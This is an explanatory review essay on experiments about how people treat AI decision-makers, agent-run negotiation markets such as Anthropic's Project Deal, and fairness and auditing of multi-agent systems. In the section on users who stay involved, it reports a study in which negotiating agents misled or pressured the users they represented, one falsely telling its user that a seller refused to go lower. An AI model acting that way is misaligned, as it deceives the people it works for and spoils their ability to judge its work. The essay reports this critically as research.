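### What people do when ChatGPT decides for someone else

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment on choices with real money at stake. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played games and 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from people's. ChatGPT always acted for another participant, who received whatever it earned, so anyone who treated the AI badly was taking money from a person.

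The players faced seven decisions in five games, including the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, a sender can pass on 2 units of money, which the experimenters triple, and the receiver decides how much of the 6 to return. In the stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates, but it is risky because they might not. In the coordination game, both players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list of five. Where the AI's involvement was disclosed, players made one decision for a human partner and another for ChatGPT.

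| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the other side with money | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Pick the most common planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest ultimatum offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |

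All seven differences were statistically significant, though the last was tiny. Players also said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person, even though the money still went to that person. In some groups, people could personalise the AI by answering seven questions about their character and values, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. Personalisation made no difference to how others treated the AI.

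Dvorak and colleagues combined the seven decisions into an index on which higher values mean choices that tend to raise payoffs. When chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, the index was 0.69 towards people and 0.65 towards the AI. When the partner chose whether to delegate, it was 0.71 towards people and 0.63 towards the AI. Prosocial behaviour towards the AI was not significantly lower when the partner had chosen to use it, so the wider gap is not clear evidence that players punished delegation. The gap may also have widened because players were a little kinder to partners who decided for themselves.

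Because each player answered for a person and for ChatGPT side by side, the contrast may have exaggerated the differences. The British and American raters each judged only one kind of decision-maker, so their ratings don't have this problem.

### Telling people that an AI decides

In other groups, players knew that their partner could delegate to ChatGPT but not whether the partner had done so. They expected delegation to be common, yet they treated the partner like a person, with an index of 0.71. The adverse reaction therefore depended on knowing, not just suspecting, that the AI had decided.

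People delegated 41 per cent of their decisions when they could do so secretly and 38 per cent when the other side would know. Dvorak and colleagues think some of them foresaw how the other side would react. Secret delegation would often have gone undetected. From the decisions alone, raters could pick out ChatGPT's better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56 per cent of the time. When they also saw written reasons, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game.

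Companies have an incentive to hide their use of AI, since people may treat an AI better when they don't know about it. But an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her can't object to its use. Dvorak and colleagues recommend keeping disclosure and adding measures that build trust, such as independent testing.

People may also disbelieve a statement that no AI was involved. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), 491 British participants could spend their own money to reduce the bonuses of people who had counted emojis in a series of grids. Each token they spent destroyed five of the other person's 100 tokens. On average, participants destroyed 36 per cent of the bonus of someone who had used an LLM for every grid. They punished people who reported not using the LLM more than people the experimenters had observed not using it.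 But among heavy users, they punished observed use more than admitted use.

The participants punished someone for avoiding effort, not for letting a machine make a decision about others. An applicant might still doubt a company's assurance that a recruiter read her CV, but if it were false, her reasons for being angry would differ from the participants'.

### Why neither kind of study predicts the mixed case

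ChatGPT cooperated every time in Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, so two copies playing each other would have done the same. People planned to cooperate with other people 56 per cent of the time. They cooperated with ChatGPT only 49 per cent of the time, although averaging the AI-only and human-only rates would have predicted more than 56 per cent. Neither an agent-only study nor a people-only study could have shown this, because neither measures how people respond to the AI.

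Total payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt rose when ChatGPT took part, because it cooperated enough to more than offset people's lower cooperation. The extra money went largely to the players without AI support. Someone who evaluated the system by its average payoff would have called it an improvement and missed the change in how people treated those who used it.

A machine's decision can also affect how people later treat one another. *AI-induced indifference* (2025) reports four experiments with 2,425 participants in total. People who had received an unfair allocation from an AI were less likely to pay to punish an unfair person in a later, unrelated decision than people who had received one from a human. They also blamed the AI less, and the paper argues that this weakened their desire to punish injustice. If so, putting an AI in charge of one decision could weaken a fairness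 norm among people who are no longer dealing with the AI.

### Are the differences large enough to matter?

The largest shift in the British ratings was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. Neighbouring answers are two thirds of a point apart, so the shift is as large as if about three in ten raters had moved down one answer. It is also close to the difference between the ratings for giving and taking in Krupka and Weber's experiment, which was 0.19 to 0.23 when the dictator ended up with $6 to $9. That difference helped predict behaviour, but mainly because the rating for the equal split stayed the same. In the LLM experiment, the rating for the equal split also fell, so the shift may affect people's choices less than its size suggests.

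The differences in behaviour also vary in size. Ultimatum offers to ChatGPT were only 6 per cent lower, which a company might reasonably ignore, but a fall in trust from 74 to 62 per cent would be hard to dismiss.

Some experiments find no difference in how people treat AI agents and humans. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) found that participants distributing resources favoured whichever agent had made the same choices as they had, and did so similarly for AI agents and humans. The team had expected people to discriminate more strongly against the AI agents.

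*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports the most careful null result. In each group, three people and a bot each received 100 tokens per round for ten rounds and could put any number into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four, so contributors got back only 0.375 tokens for each token they put in. Some groups believed the bot was a person, and others knew it was an AI.

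The label changed average contributions by an estimated 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out a difference of 5 or more. The label also made no significant difference to how appropriate people rated various contributions, although they were not specifically rating an AI's contributions.

However, players saw only the group's total, and their contributions did not differ significantly between groups whose bot gave everything and groups whose bot gave nothing. They may hardly have noticed what the fourth member did, which would help explain why they didn't react to whether it was a human or a bot. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to groups that see only the total. They also cite Makovi and colleagues, who found lower cooperation when people believed that all their partners were machines.

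This limit could matter for the hiring company. An applicant who sees only a shortlist that a recruiter and four agents produced can't tell who contributed what either. She might react less to the AI's involvement than someone who receives an offer directly from ChatGPT.

### Judgements and behaviour

People don't always do what they call appropriate. *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) reports that people playing 21 rounds of the ultimatum game rejected low offers more often when they came from an AI than from a person, and generous offers less often. Niszczota and Antoniou's raters found it equally acceptable to reject low offers from either, and more acceptable to reject generous offers from an LLM. In an older experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, which Niszczota and Antoniou discuss, people reacted worse to low offers from people than from a computer.

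These conflicts make it very hard to predict rejections from ratings. They may arise because the ratings concerned a single round, while the players in the newer experiment could learn what to expect. The AI in 2003 was also a much simpler program, and people may not have thought it could treat them unfairly.

The claim that people apply different standards to machines is supported by behavior as well as ratings. Dvorak and colleagues' players made choices with money at stake, and Niszczota and Grützner's participants gave up money to punish LLM users. It remains uncertain which way the standards differ in a given situation, which is a reason to observe people in that situation.

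### Will people get used to it?

Dvorak and colleagues used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, and people now deal with AI far more often. However, nearly half of their participants had already used ChatGPT, and earlier use did not significantly reduce the adverse reaction. The players received no feedback between games, so they could not learn that ChatGPT was a very cooperative partner.

In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 participants in laboratories at two British universities played seven series of prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round, a series had an 80 per cent chance of continuing. Some participants could chat with their partner before the first round or before every round.

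Without chat, participants cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds, although GPT-5.2 almost always opened by cooperating. One conversation before each series raised this to 84 per cent, and talking before every round raised it only to 85 per cent. Participants who talked with a person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who talked with the AI, although this gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three series.

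Experience probably helped too. Without chat, both sides cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds in the first three series and 52 per cent in the last three. But people also learn to cooperate with other people, and the experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show how much of the increase came from getting used to an AI.

These results are good evidence that lower cooperation with AI is not permanent, but they don't show that people came to treat the AI as they treat a person. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that, with chat before every round, 40 per cent of participants playing against a person used tit-for-tat, copying their partner's previous move, and 15 per cent cooperated unconditionally. Against GPT-5.2, they estimate that none used tit-for-tat and 40 per cent cooperated unconditionally. Tit-for-tat resembles a norm of returning what one receives, whereas unconditional cooperation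 may just reflect confidence that the machine is predictable.

The estimates are rough because when nearly everyone cooperates, there are few defections to show who would have retaliated. Chats with the AI could also last up to 120 seconds, compared with 40 seconds between people, to allow for the AI's slower replies. Still, a researcher who compared only the cooperation rates would have missed a possible difference in the rules people followed.

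### From games to a shortlist

Almost all of this evidence comes from small sums and invented situations, mostly in Britain and the United States. Two studies that Anwar and Georgalos cite are closer to practice. Dargnies and colleagues found that people were averse to the use of algorithms in hiring, even when the algorithms outperformed human evaluators. Almog and colleagues found that AI oversight changed human decisions in professional tennis. Both studies suggest that reactions to AI are not limited to experiments on dividing £10, but neither gives a figure the hiring company could apply to its own applicants.

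The experiments also differ from the company's system because participants faced only one AI at a time. If four agents produce a shortlist together, applicants might blame the agent that scored them, the recruiter who relied on it or the company that bought the system. Their fairness standards might depend on which one they blame, but none of these experiments tested that.

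## Users whose agents bargain for them

The last premise in the case against agent-only studies is that people have roles in deployed systems that formal games leave out, and the first of these is the user. When two agents split 10 points in a game, neither acts for a person who wanted something, told the agent how to get it and has to live with the result. A study without users can't show whether an agent would get a user what she wants, or whether she would know if it didn't.

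### An office market run by agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a week-long classifieds market for 69 of its San Francisco employees in December 2025 and described it in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions, and everyone got $100 to spend.

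The agents then traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform. The system called on them at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. No human could step in, and no agent could ask its user to approve a sale.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants saw all four sets of results and answered a survey about them. They learned only afterward that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and they then brought in their belongings to exchange. The agents in that market had listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

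### What the stronger model was worth

Comparing the average prices that the two models obtained would be misleading, because one agent might have a snowboard to sell and another a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic used a regression with fixed effects, which gives each item and each market its own baseline:

price = item baseline + market baseline + 2.68 × S − 2.45 × B

S is 1 if the seller's agent runs on Opus and 0 if it runs on Haiku, and B is defined the same way for the buyer's agent. For an item that would sell for $20 between two Haiku agents, the formula predicts a price of $22.68 with an Opus seller, $17.55 with an Opus buyer and $20.23 with Opus on both sides.

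The item baseline removes everything about an item that stays the same across markets, such as its quality and how many people want it. The estimates therefore depend on the 161 items that sold at least twice. The market baseline removes any general difference in prices between the four markets. Neither baseline accounts for how a deal came about. If an Opus agent found a keener buyer, the $2.68 partly reflects better searching as well as better haggling, though the seller gets the extra money either way.

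Anthropic compared each participant's number of deals and satisfaction in one mixed market with the same participant's results in the other. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per user | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
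| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| User's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so each price difference is about a fifth of a typical sale. Some gaps were much larger. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

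### What the users noticed

In the survey, participants rated each deal on a seven-point scale, where the ends meant unfair to one side or the other and 4 meant fair to both. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Participants also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage.

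That conclusion is a little too strong. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus. If 61 per cent of all users preferred it, as 17 of these 28 did, a sample this small would show a significant preference only about one time in six. The satisfaction estimate also has a margin of error of roughly half a point either way, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

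Averaging scores on the fairness scale can also hide unfairness, because opposite complaints cancel out. Suppose a low score means the deal was unfair to the seller and a high score means it was unfair to the buyer. A deal in which a Haiku agent sells too cheaply might score 2, and one in which a Haiku agent pays too much might score 6. The average is 4, although both Haiku users lost out.

Still, the same small experiment detected the difference in prices, but the users' ratings did not reliably reflect it. These users were also unusually likely to notice the problem, since they could compare four results. Someone who lets an agent negotiate her starting salary sees only one figure and never learns what a better agent would have got her.

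The loss may also have mattered less to the participants than it would to an economist. One participant told Claude that the other traders would be coworkers and that it was important to come across as nice, not as a haggler. For that user, selling for $3 below the best price may have been the right outcome. Completing two fewer deals is harder to dismiss, at least for people who joined to clear out their closets.

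### How far the office market generalises

The participants were volunteers who worked for an AI company, so they were probably more comfortable than most people with letting Claude trade for them. They also had little reason to exploit one another. Anthropic was studying its own products and has a commercial interest in showing that its more powerful model is worth having, though it also published the finding that users could hardly tell the difference between the models.

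Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. If less satisfied participants were more likely to drop out, the ratings are too favourable. The real market used only Opus, so nobody had to sell a bike at the price Haiku negotiated. Participants rated the Haiku deals believing they might turn out to be real, and their ratings might have been different if they had had to honour those deals.

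### Would a market without people have found the same?

An agent-only study had already found the price gap. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents haggled over real products such as cars and electronics, with retail prices from the market and wholesale costs estimated by an LLM. The study compared pairs in which both agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 with pairs in which one side used a weaker model. Weaker sellers earned 9.5 per cent less on average, and weaker buyers paid up to about 2 per cent more. Anthropic notes the similarity to its finding.

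A more capable model does not always negotiate a larger share of the gains, though Project Deal might suggest that it does. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a larger agent-only study, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller in a supply chain, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The more capable model tended to get the larger share when both models came from the same company, as Opus did against Haiku in Project Deal, but this pattern often failed between models from different companies. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, while Google's Gemini kept 48 per cent. Project Deal could not have shown this, even with more employees, because it compared only two Claude models.

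Researchers can also use agent-only markets to measure how good a deal could have been. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks in which synthetic buyers and sellers negotiate over shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flats. Each agent has hidden instructions about how much the price and other terms are worth to it, so the researchers can calculate the best possible contract.

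Suppose a buyer values a phone at $100 and fast delivery at another $20. The phone costs the seller $60, and fast delivery costs $5. If they agree on $80 with slow delivery, each gains $20, for a total of $40. If they agree on $92.50 with fast delivery, each gains $27.50, for a total of $55, which is the maximum. Changing the price only moves money from one to the other, but including fast delivery adds $15 to their total gain.

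AgenticPay calculates the buyer's and seller's shares by dividing each side's gain by the maximum total gain. A deal counts as efficient if the two shares add up to nearly 1, and as fair if their product is at least 0.20. The fairness standard is lenient, since an efficient deal can pass even if one side takes 72 per cent of the gains (0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 0.20).

The five models tested nearly always reached an agreement, but their deals left between 33 and 43 per cent of the possible gains unused. No model made deals that were both efficient and balanced more than 8.9 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an efficient deal in 21.2 per cent of its agreements, but most of those were lopsided.

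Project Deal has no comparable figure, because nobody knows what the ping-pong balls were worth to each person in the office. But AgenticPay can score an agent only against preferences that the researchers wrote down. When the Anthropic employees met to exchange their goods, one discovered that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A benchmark would miss the problem he pointed out and count the purchase as a success if the instructions said he liked snowboards and the price was within his budget.

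### Same model, different instructions

Most agent-only studies give every agent in a role the same prompt apart from a few details. This makes models easier to compare, but it removes the variation in how real users would prompt their agents.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate the sale of a used Toyota. Everyone wrote one set for the buyer and one for the seller, and could test them in as many practice negotiations as they liked. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Each participant's bonus depended on how much of it their two agents won, so everyone had the same goal.

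The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who bargained over the same car themselves. The prompt writers' personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation, even though the agents were given no information about these characteristics, and a numerical representation of the prompts' text explained 63 per cent. Gender and personality both predicted how well someone's agents did, sometimes in the opposite direction from when people bargained for themselves. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. They also found that better models made little difference.

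Project Deal seems to contradict this. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively were not significantly more likely to sell their items and did not pay less for what they bought. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also asked for about $26 more in the interviews, and the price advantage was no longer significant once Anthropic took this into account.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. An asking price is itself an instruction, so removing its effect removes one of the main ways a user can influence an agent. Some of those higher prices may have reflected better items, but others may have been good tactics. Claude's interview also gathered everyone's wishes in much the same way, which would have helped people who are bad at writing prompts, whereas participants in the car experiment had to write a whole bargaining strategy themselves.

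Other agent-only experiments suggest that instructions about patience matter. Liang and Xu set each agent's patience by telling it how much value a deal would lose with every round of delay. These settings accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the agents split the deal. A company can tell its agent to act patiently even when the company is in a hurry, so a user who doesn't know about this setting may lose money to one who does.

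A user can also get a worse deal by being open about what she can afford. In the experiments of Zhu, Sun and colleagues, agents with large budgets obtained smaller discounts than agents with small ones. The discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Part of this difference probably arises because an agent with a small budget can only accept a low price. But some agents with large budgets told the seller how much they had and then paid more than the retail price.

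Rewording a request seems to matter less than which agent receives it. In 1,049 games reported in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one agent held money and another asked for some. Reframing the appeal changed the messages but not the outcomes. Which agent held the money explained about half of the variation in how much was transferred, while which agent asked for it explained about 2 per cent. The holder's share fell to 22 per cent when the most extreme agents were excluded. The experiment tested only one change of framing.

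Tone can still affect whether agents reach a deal. In February 2025, people from around the world entered agents in an online tournament after refining their prompts in practice negotiations over a used lamp. Warmth helped the agents reach deals, according to MIT Sloan. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the tournament paper, notes that agents trained on human writing may respond to warmth much as people do. The employee who wanted to seem nice may therefore have given up less than a hard bargainer would expect.

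### Users who stay involved

The employees in Project Deal had no contact with their agents once trading began. Many real users will want to check on an agent or approve its deals, and doing so can change the result.

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an Advisor that suggested moves, one with a Coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and one with a Delegate that could act for the player. The same model powered all three, and in a test with only agents it had traded better than people do. Of the participants, 44 per cent liked the Advisor best and 19 per cent the Delegate, but the group's total gains rose significantly only when the Delegate was available. With the Advisor and the Coach, people often changed or ignored good proposals.

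The agent-only test therefore accurately measured how well the model could trade, but it was a poor predictor of what people would gain from having it. Preferring the Advisor isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may be willing to give up some money to keep control.

Access to a user may change the agents' behaviour too. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared negotiations in which an agent had only written instructions with others in which it could consult its user. Across 11,200 runs with eight models, agents with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. But in 14.3 per cent of the runs with a user, the agent misled or unduly pressured that user. One agent urged its user to accept a price by falsely claiming that the seller had refused to go lower.

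The rate ranged from 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal. When the user replied to everything with "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared, but agents still misled or pressured the user in 8.6 per cent of runs.

LLMs played the users in this experiment, and another LLM identified the misbehaviour. Pan and colleagues call for studies with human users, who might catch a false report or might be more easily fooled than LLMs. Even so, the experiment shows that a simulation that leaves out users can miss a whole type of failure, in which agents mislead the users they represent.

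### A fair deal and a deal that seems fair

These results complicate the case for human participants. If studies include users to find out whether they perceive a system as fair, Project Deal suggests that users may call it fair while losing a fifth of the price of a typical item. An agent that misreports the negotiation makes this worse, because its user then judges a deal that didn't happen the way she thinks it did. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys could give some customers a worse agent for years without receiving a complaint.

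Perceived fairness therefore can't be the only test, but *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) shows that prices can't be either. In its experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a fictional web address. In some pairs, after the two made a deal, an LLM interviewed each person in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted.

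The pairs adopted the revised deal 87 per cent of the time. People in these pairs were 0.74 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who had no such help, and they considered the outcome fairer. The LLM rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that suited both sides, so a researcher who compared only prices would have found almost no effect.

Yang and Nyarko take the high acceptance rate as evidence that the LLM routinely found deals that made at least one person better off and nobody worse off. But people who can't tell a good deal from a bad one, as in Project Deal, may also accept a bad revision, especially from an adviser who seems neutral. Independently calculating what each deal was worth to each person, as AgenticPay does for its synthetic traders, would provide better evidence.

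The employees rated individual deals without knowing that chance had given some of them a weaker agent, so their answers don't show whether they would have considered that arrangement fair. The seller who got $38 for the folding bike might have objected strongly on learning that another agent would have got $65, or might not have minded the difference in a sale among colleagues. The price gap alone doesn't settle which reaction is justified, because people accept some unequal advantages in bargaining, such as having more experience, and resent others. To find out what users think of having unequal agents, a researcher would have to tell them about the inequality and ask again.

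## Auditors and people affected by the decisions

The employees in Anthropic's market had agreed to let an agent act for them, but someone who applies for a loan usually has no agent in the system that assesses her and may not know the system exists. The recipient in the dictator game is just as powerless, but she hasn't applied for anything, so the game can't test whether a decision-maker reads an application properly or gives a good reason for its decision.

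Two agent-only studies come closer to practice because their agents make decisions about people.

### Three models discuss a borrower

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested whether groups of LLMs treat men and women more equally or less equally than the same LLMs do individually. They used two standard datasets from the 1990s. In one, the models had to predict whether customers of a German bank were high credit risks. In the other, they had to predict whether adults in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year.

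Three different LLMs discussed each person until they agreed or had completed five rounds. If they still disagreed, the last model's answer counted. In one form of discussion, the models read one another's answers and suggested improvements. In the other, each model wrote a draft before reading the others' drafts. The researchers ran 12 groups of LLMs on 488 people from the income data and 8 groups on 763 people from the credit data.

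Their simplest measure of bias is the difference between a system's accuracy for men and for women. The table gives this difference for three of the groups on the income data.

| Models in the group | Gap for each model alone | Gap for the group in the two forms of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
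| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

The group with Mistral Nemo had a larger gap than any of its members, while the group with GPT-4.1 mini had a smaller one. A bank that tested each model separately could not have predicted either result.

Madigan and colleagues then calculated the proportional change in bias for every group and each of its members:

change = (group's bias − single model's bias) / single model's bias

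Most changes were small. At the median, the accuracy gap fell by 3 per cent on the income data and 8 per cent on the credit data. But at the 95th percentile it rose by 38 and 45 per cent, and at the 99th it more than doubled. The largest increases were in the gap in precision, the share of a system's positive predictions that are correct. At the 99th percentile on the income data, the group's precision gap was about ten times the single model's.

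Proportional changes can make a small problem look dramatic. A gap that grows from 0.01 to 0.10 rises by 900 per cent, while one that grows from 0.20 to 0.30 rises by only 50 per cent, although the second increase is larger in absolute terms. Also, 12 groups of three models give only a few dozen comparisons, so the 99th percentile depends on one or two cases.

Some of the differences in the table may also be noise. If about a third of the 488 people were women, as in the full dataset, different answers about three women could raise the gap from 0.115 to 0.133. Madigan and colleagues' advice to test the whole system is still sound, because it assumes only that a group of agents can behave differently from its members.

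### Two agents share out hospital beds

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, two agents divide a hospital's scarce resources, including three intensive-care beds, two ventilators and 80 hours of nursing a week, among eight patients. One agent draws on texts about an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory of justice. It debates for three rounds with an opponent that either has no such guidance or is instructed to put demographic groups ahead of clinical need. The researchers generated 50 sets of patients and ran each set with six theories and both kinds of opponent, for 600 debates in total.

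Each patient's score is the share of her needs for which she received anything at all. A patient who needs an intensive-care bed, a ventilator and nursing, and gets the bed and one hour of nursing, scores 2/3. Each theory has its own metric based on these scores. For Rawls's theory, it is the score of the worst-off patient.

When the agent with Rawlsian texts argued with the unguided agent, its final allocation scored 0.668 on this metric and the unguided agent's scored 0.371. When it argued with the biased agent, its own allocation was worse, at 0.593, and the biased agent's scored 0.061. The biased agent was therefore still leaving some patients with almost nothing after three rounds of argument.

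The paper nevertheless argues that debate can produce a joint allocation that is fairer than what either agent would have reached alone. Its main results score each agent's final allocation separately, which makes the claim hard to verify. The results do show that an agent's proposals depend on which agent it negotiates with.

The results also show that an agent's instructions are a poor guide to what it will do. The agent given utilitarian texts scored 5.17 on the utilitarian metric, lower than the 5.54 scored by an agent given prioritarian texts, which give extra weight to disadvantaged people. A hospital that wanted utilitarian decisions would have chosen the wrong agent if it had relied on the labels.

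### What the metrics leave out

Neither study consulted anyone affected by the decisions. Madigan and colleagues worked from old records, and the patients in the triage study were randomly generated, so the researchers had nobody to ask. The metrics could still show whether a group of agents makes more mistakes about women, or whether a biased agent changes another agent's allocation. A borrower could not find these patterns herself because she sees only one decision.

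Someone has to decide which mistakes matter. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 20 in each group would default. A system approves ten men who would default, refuses ten women who would have repaid, and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy is 90 per cent for both groups, so the accuracy gap is zero, even though only women are wrongly refused.

Another of Madigan and colleagues' metrics, the equalized odds difference, would reveal the problem. It compares how often the system flags real defaulters (the true positive rate, TPR) and how often it wrongly flags reliable borrowers (the false positive rate, FPR):

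|TPR for men − TPR for women| + |FPR for men − FPR for women| = |0.5 − 1| + |0 − 0.125| = 0.625

This metric gives the two differences equal weight, but the applicants might not. A woman who could not start a business may think a wrongful refusal is far worse than a bad loan. The ten men may disagree if they are now deep in debt.

People may also object to the criteria a system uses, even if it makes mistakes equally often for every group. The income prompt included a man's marital status and his role as husband in the household. A borrower might accept that a bank considers her savings but not whether she is married.

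The researchers in the triage study had to make a similar choice when they weighted patients by social disadvantage. In their example, a six-year-old refugee has a weight of 0.952 and an upper-class trauma patient aged 56 has a weight of 0.625. If both have the same chance of survival, meeting the child's needs therefore counts about one and a half times as much. Many patients might agree with that, but some might accept priority for age and not for class. The metrics also may not reflect the theories they are named after. The "libertarian" metric, for example, favours allocations that meet everyone's needs to a similar degree, although libertarians tolerate inequality.

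People affected by a decision may also want reasons for it. The models in the income discussions had to give reasons, but only to one another. The sample reply in the prompt begins "I agree with Agent 0", which wouldn't explain to a borrower why they were rejected.

Finally, people may want a chance to contest a decision, partly because they have information that the system lacks. One sample record in the credit data describes a skilled worker of 32 who wants to buy a car and whose current account balance is unknown. He could have told the bank the balance. Researchers could test part of an appeals process without people by putting an error in a file and having an agent point it out, but they would still not know whether real applicants would notice the error or bother to appeal.

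Affected parties could have their own agents. In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues propose a travel recommender in which separate agents represent travellers, hotels and third parties such as local residents, and vote on what to recommend. They suggest finding out what these groups want through existing research, surveys, interviews or joint design sessions, and checking the results with user studies and focus groups. The framework is still a proposal. If a developer skipped the consultation, the residents' agent would act on the developer's assumptions about what residents want.

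### How people see a refusal

Perceived fairness depends on the result as well as the procedure. In the *For Me or Against Me?* experiments, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer if an AI had made it than if a human had. They were also more willing to accept the decision and deal with the decision-maker again when the decision came from an AI.

This seems to conflict with the aversion to hiring algorithms that Dargnies and colleagues found. People may want a human to consider their application but take a refusal less personally when it comes from a machine. The effect could be weaker in real life, since participants in at least one experiment responded to a described scenario and had not been refused a real job or loan. The researchers also think people's views of AI can change, so news about biased systems might affect them.

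If the effect holds in practice, a company could replace a biased recruiter with equally biased agents and receive fewer complaints, so satisfaction would be as poor a guide to fairness as it was in Project Deal. Researchers who want to know what applicants think of a system need to ask both those it accepted and those it rejected. They also need someone to check its decisions for discrimination.

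### Auditing as signal detection

*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of systems that combine people and AI, expresses a common hope that human judgement can catch biased results that automated metrics miss. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

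*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports mixed evidence on whether human oversight is effective. People may rely too heavily on a system and overlook unfair outputs. Training overseers and showing them how confident the system is have helped in some studies but not others.

An auditor may miss an unfair decision because she can't tell it from a fair one, or because she suspects it but is reluctant to object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates these two causes with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. The theory assumes that every decision gives the auditor some evidence of unfairness. Unfair decisions give more on average, but some fair ones look more suspicious than some unfair ones. The auditor objects when the evidence passes her threshold.

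Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from fair and unfair decisions, measured in standard deviations. Researchers can't observe the evidence in her head, but they can work out d′ from her hit rate H (the share of unfair decisions she objects to) and her false alarm rate F (the share of fair decisions she objects to). *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, which applies the theory to people who overlook things in plain sight, gives the formula:

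d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.05) = −1.64. A common measure of the threshold is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where a higher c means more reluctance to object. Suppose two lawyers, Nora and Beth, each check the same 300 rejections, of which 60 are unfair.

| | Nora | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
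| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Threshold, c | 0 | 0.82 |
| Unfair rejections she catches | 48 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Fair rejections she questions | 48 of 240 | 12 of 240 |

Beth misses 18 more unfair rejections than Nora, mostly because she is far more reluctant to object. She is almost as good as Nora at telling fair rejections from unfair ones. When she objects, she is right 71 per cent of the time, while Nora is right half the time. The company's choice between them should depend on how much worse it is to miss an unfair rejection than to reopen a fair one.

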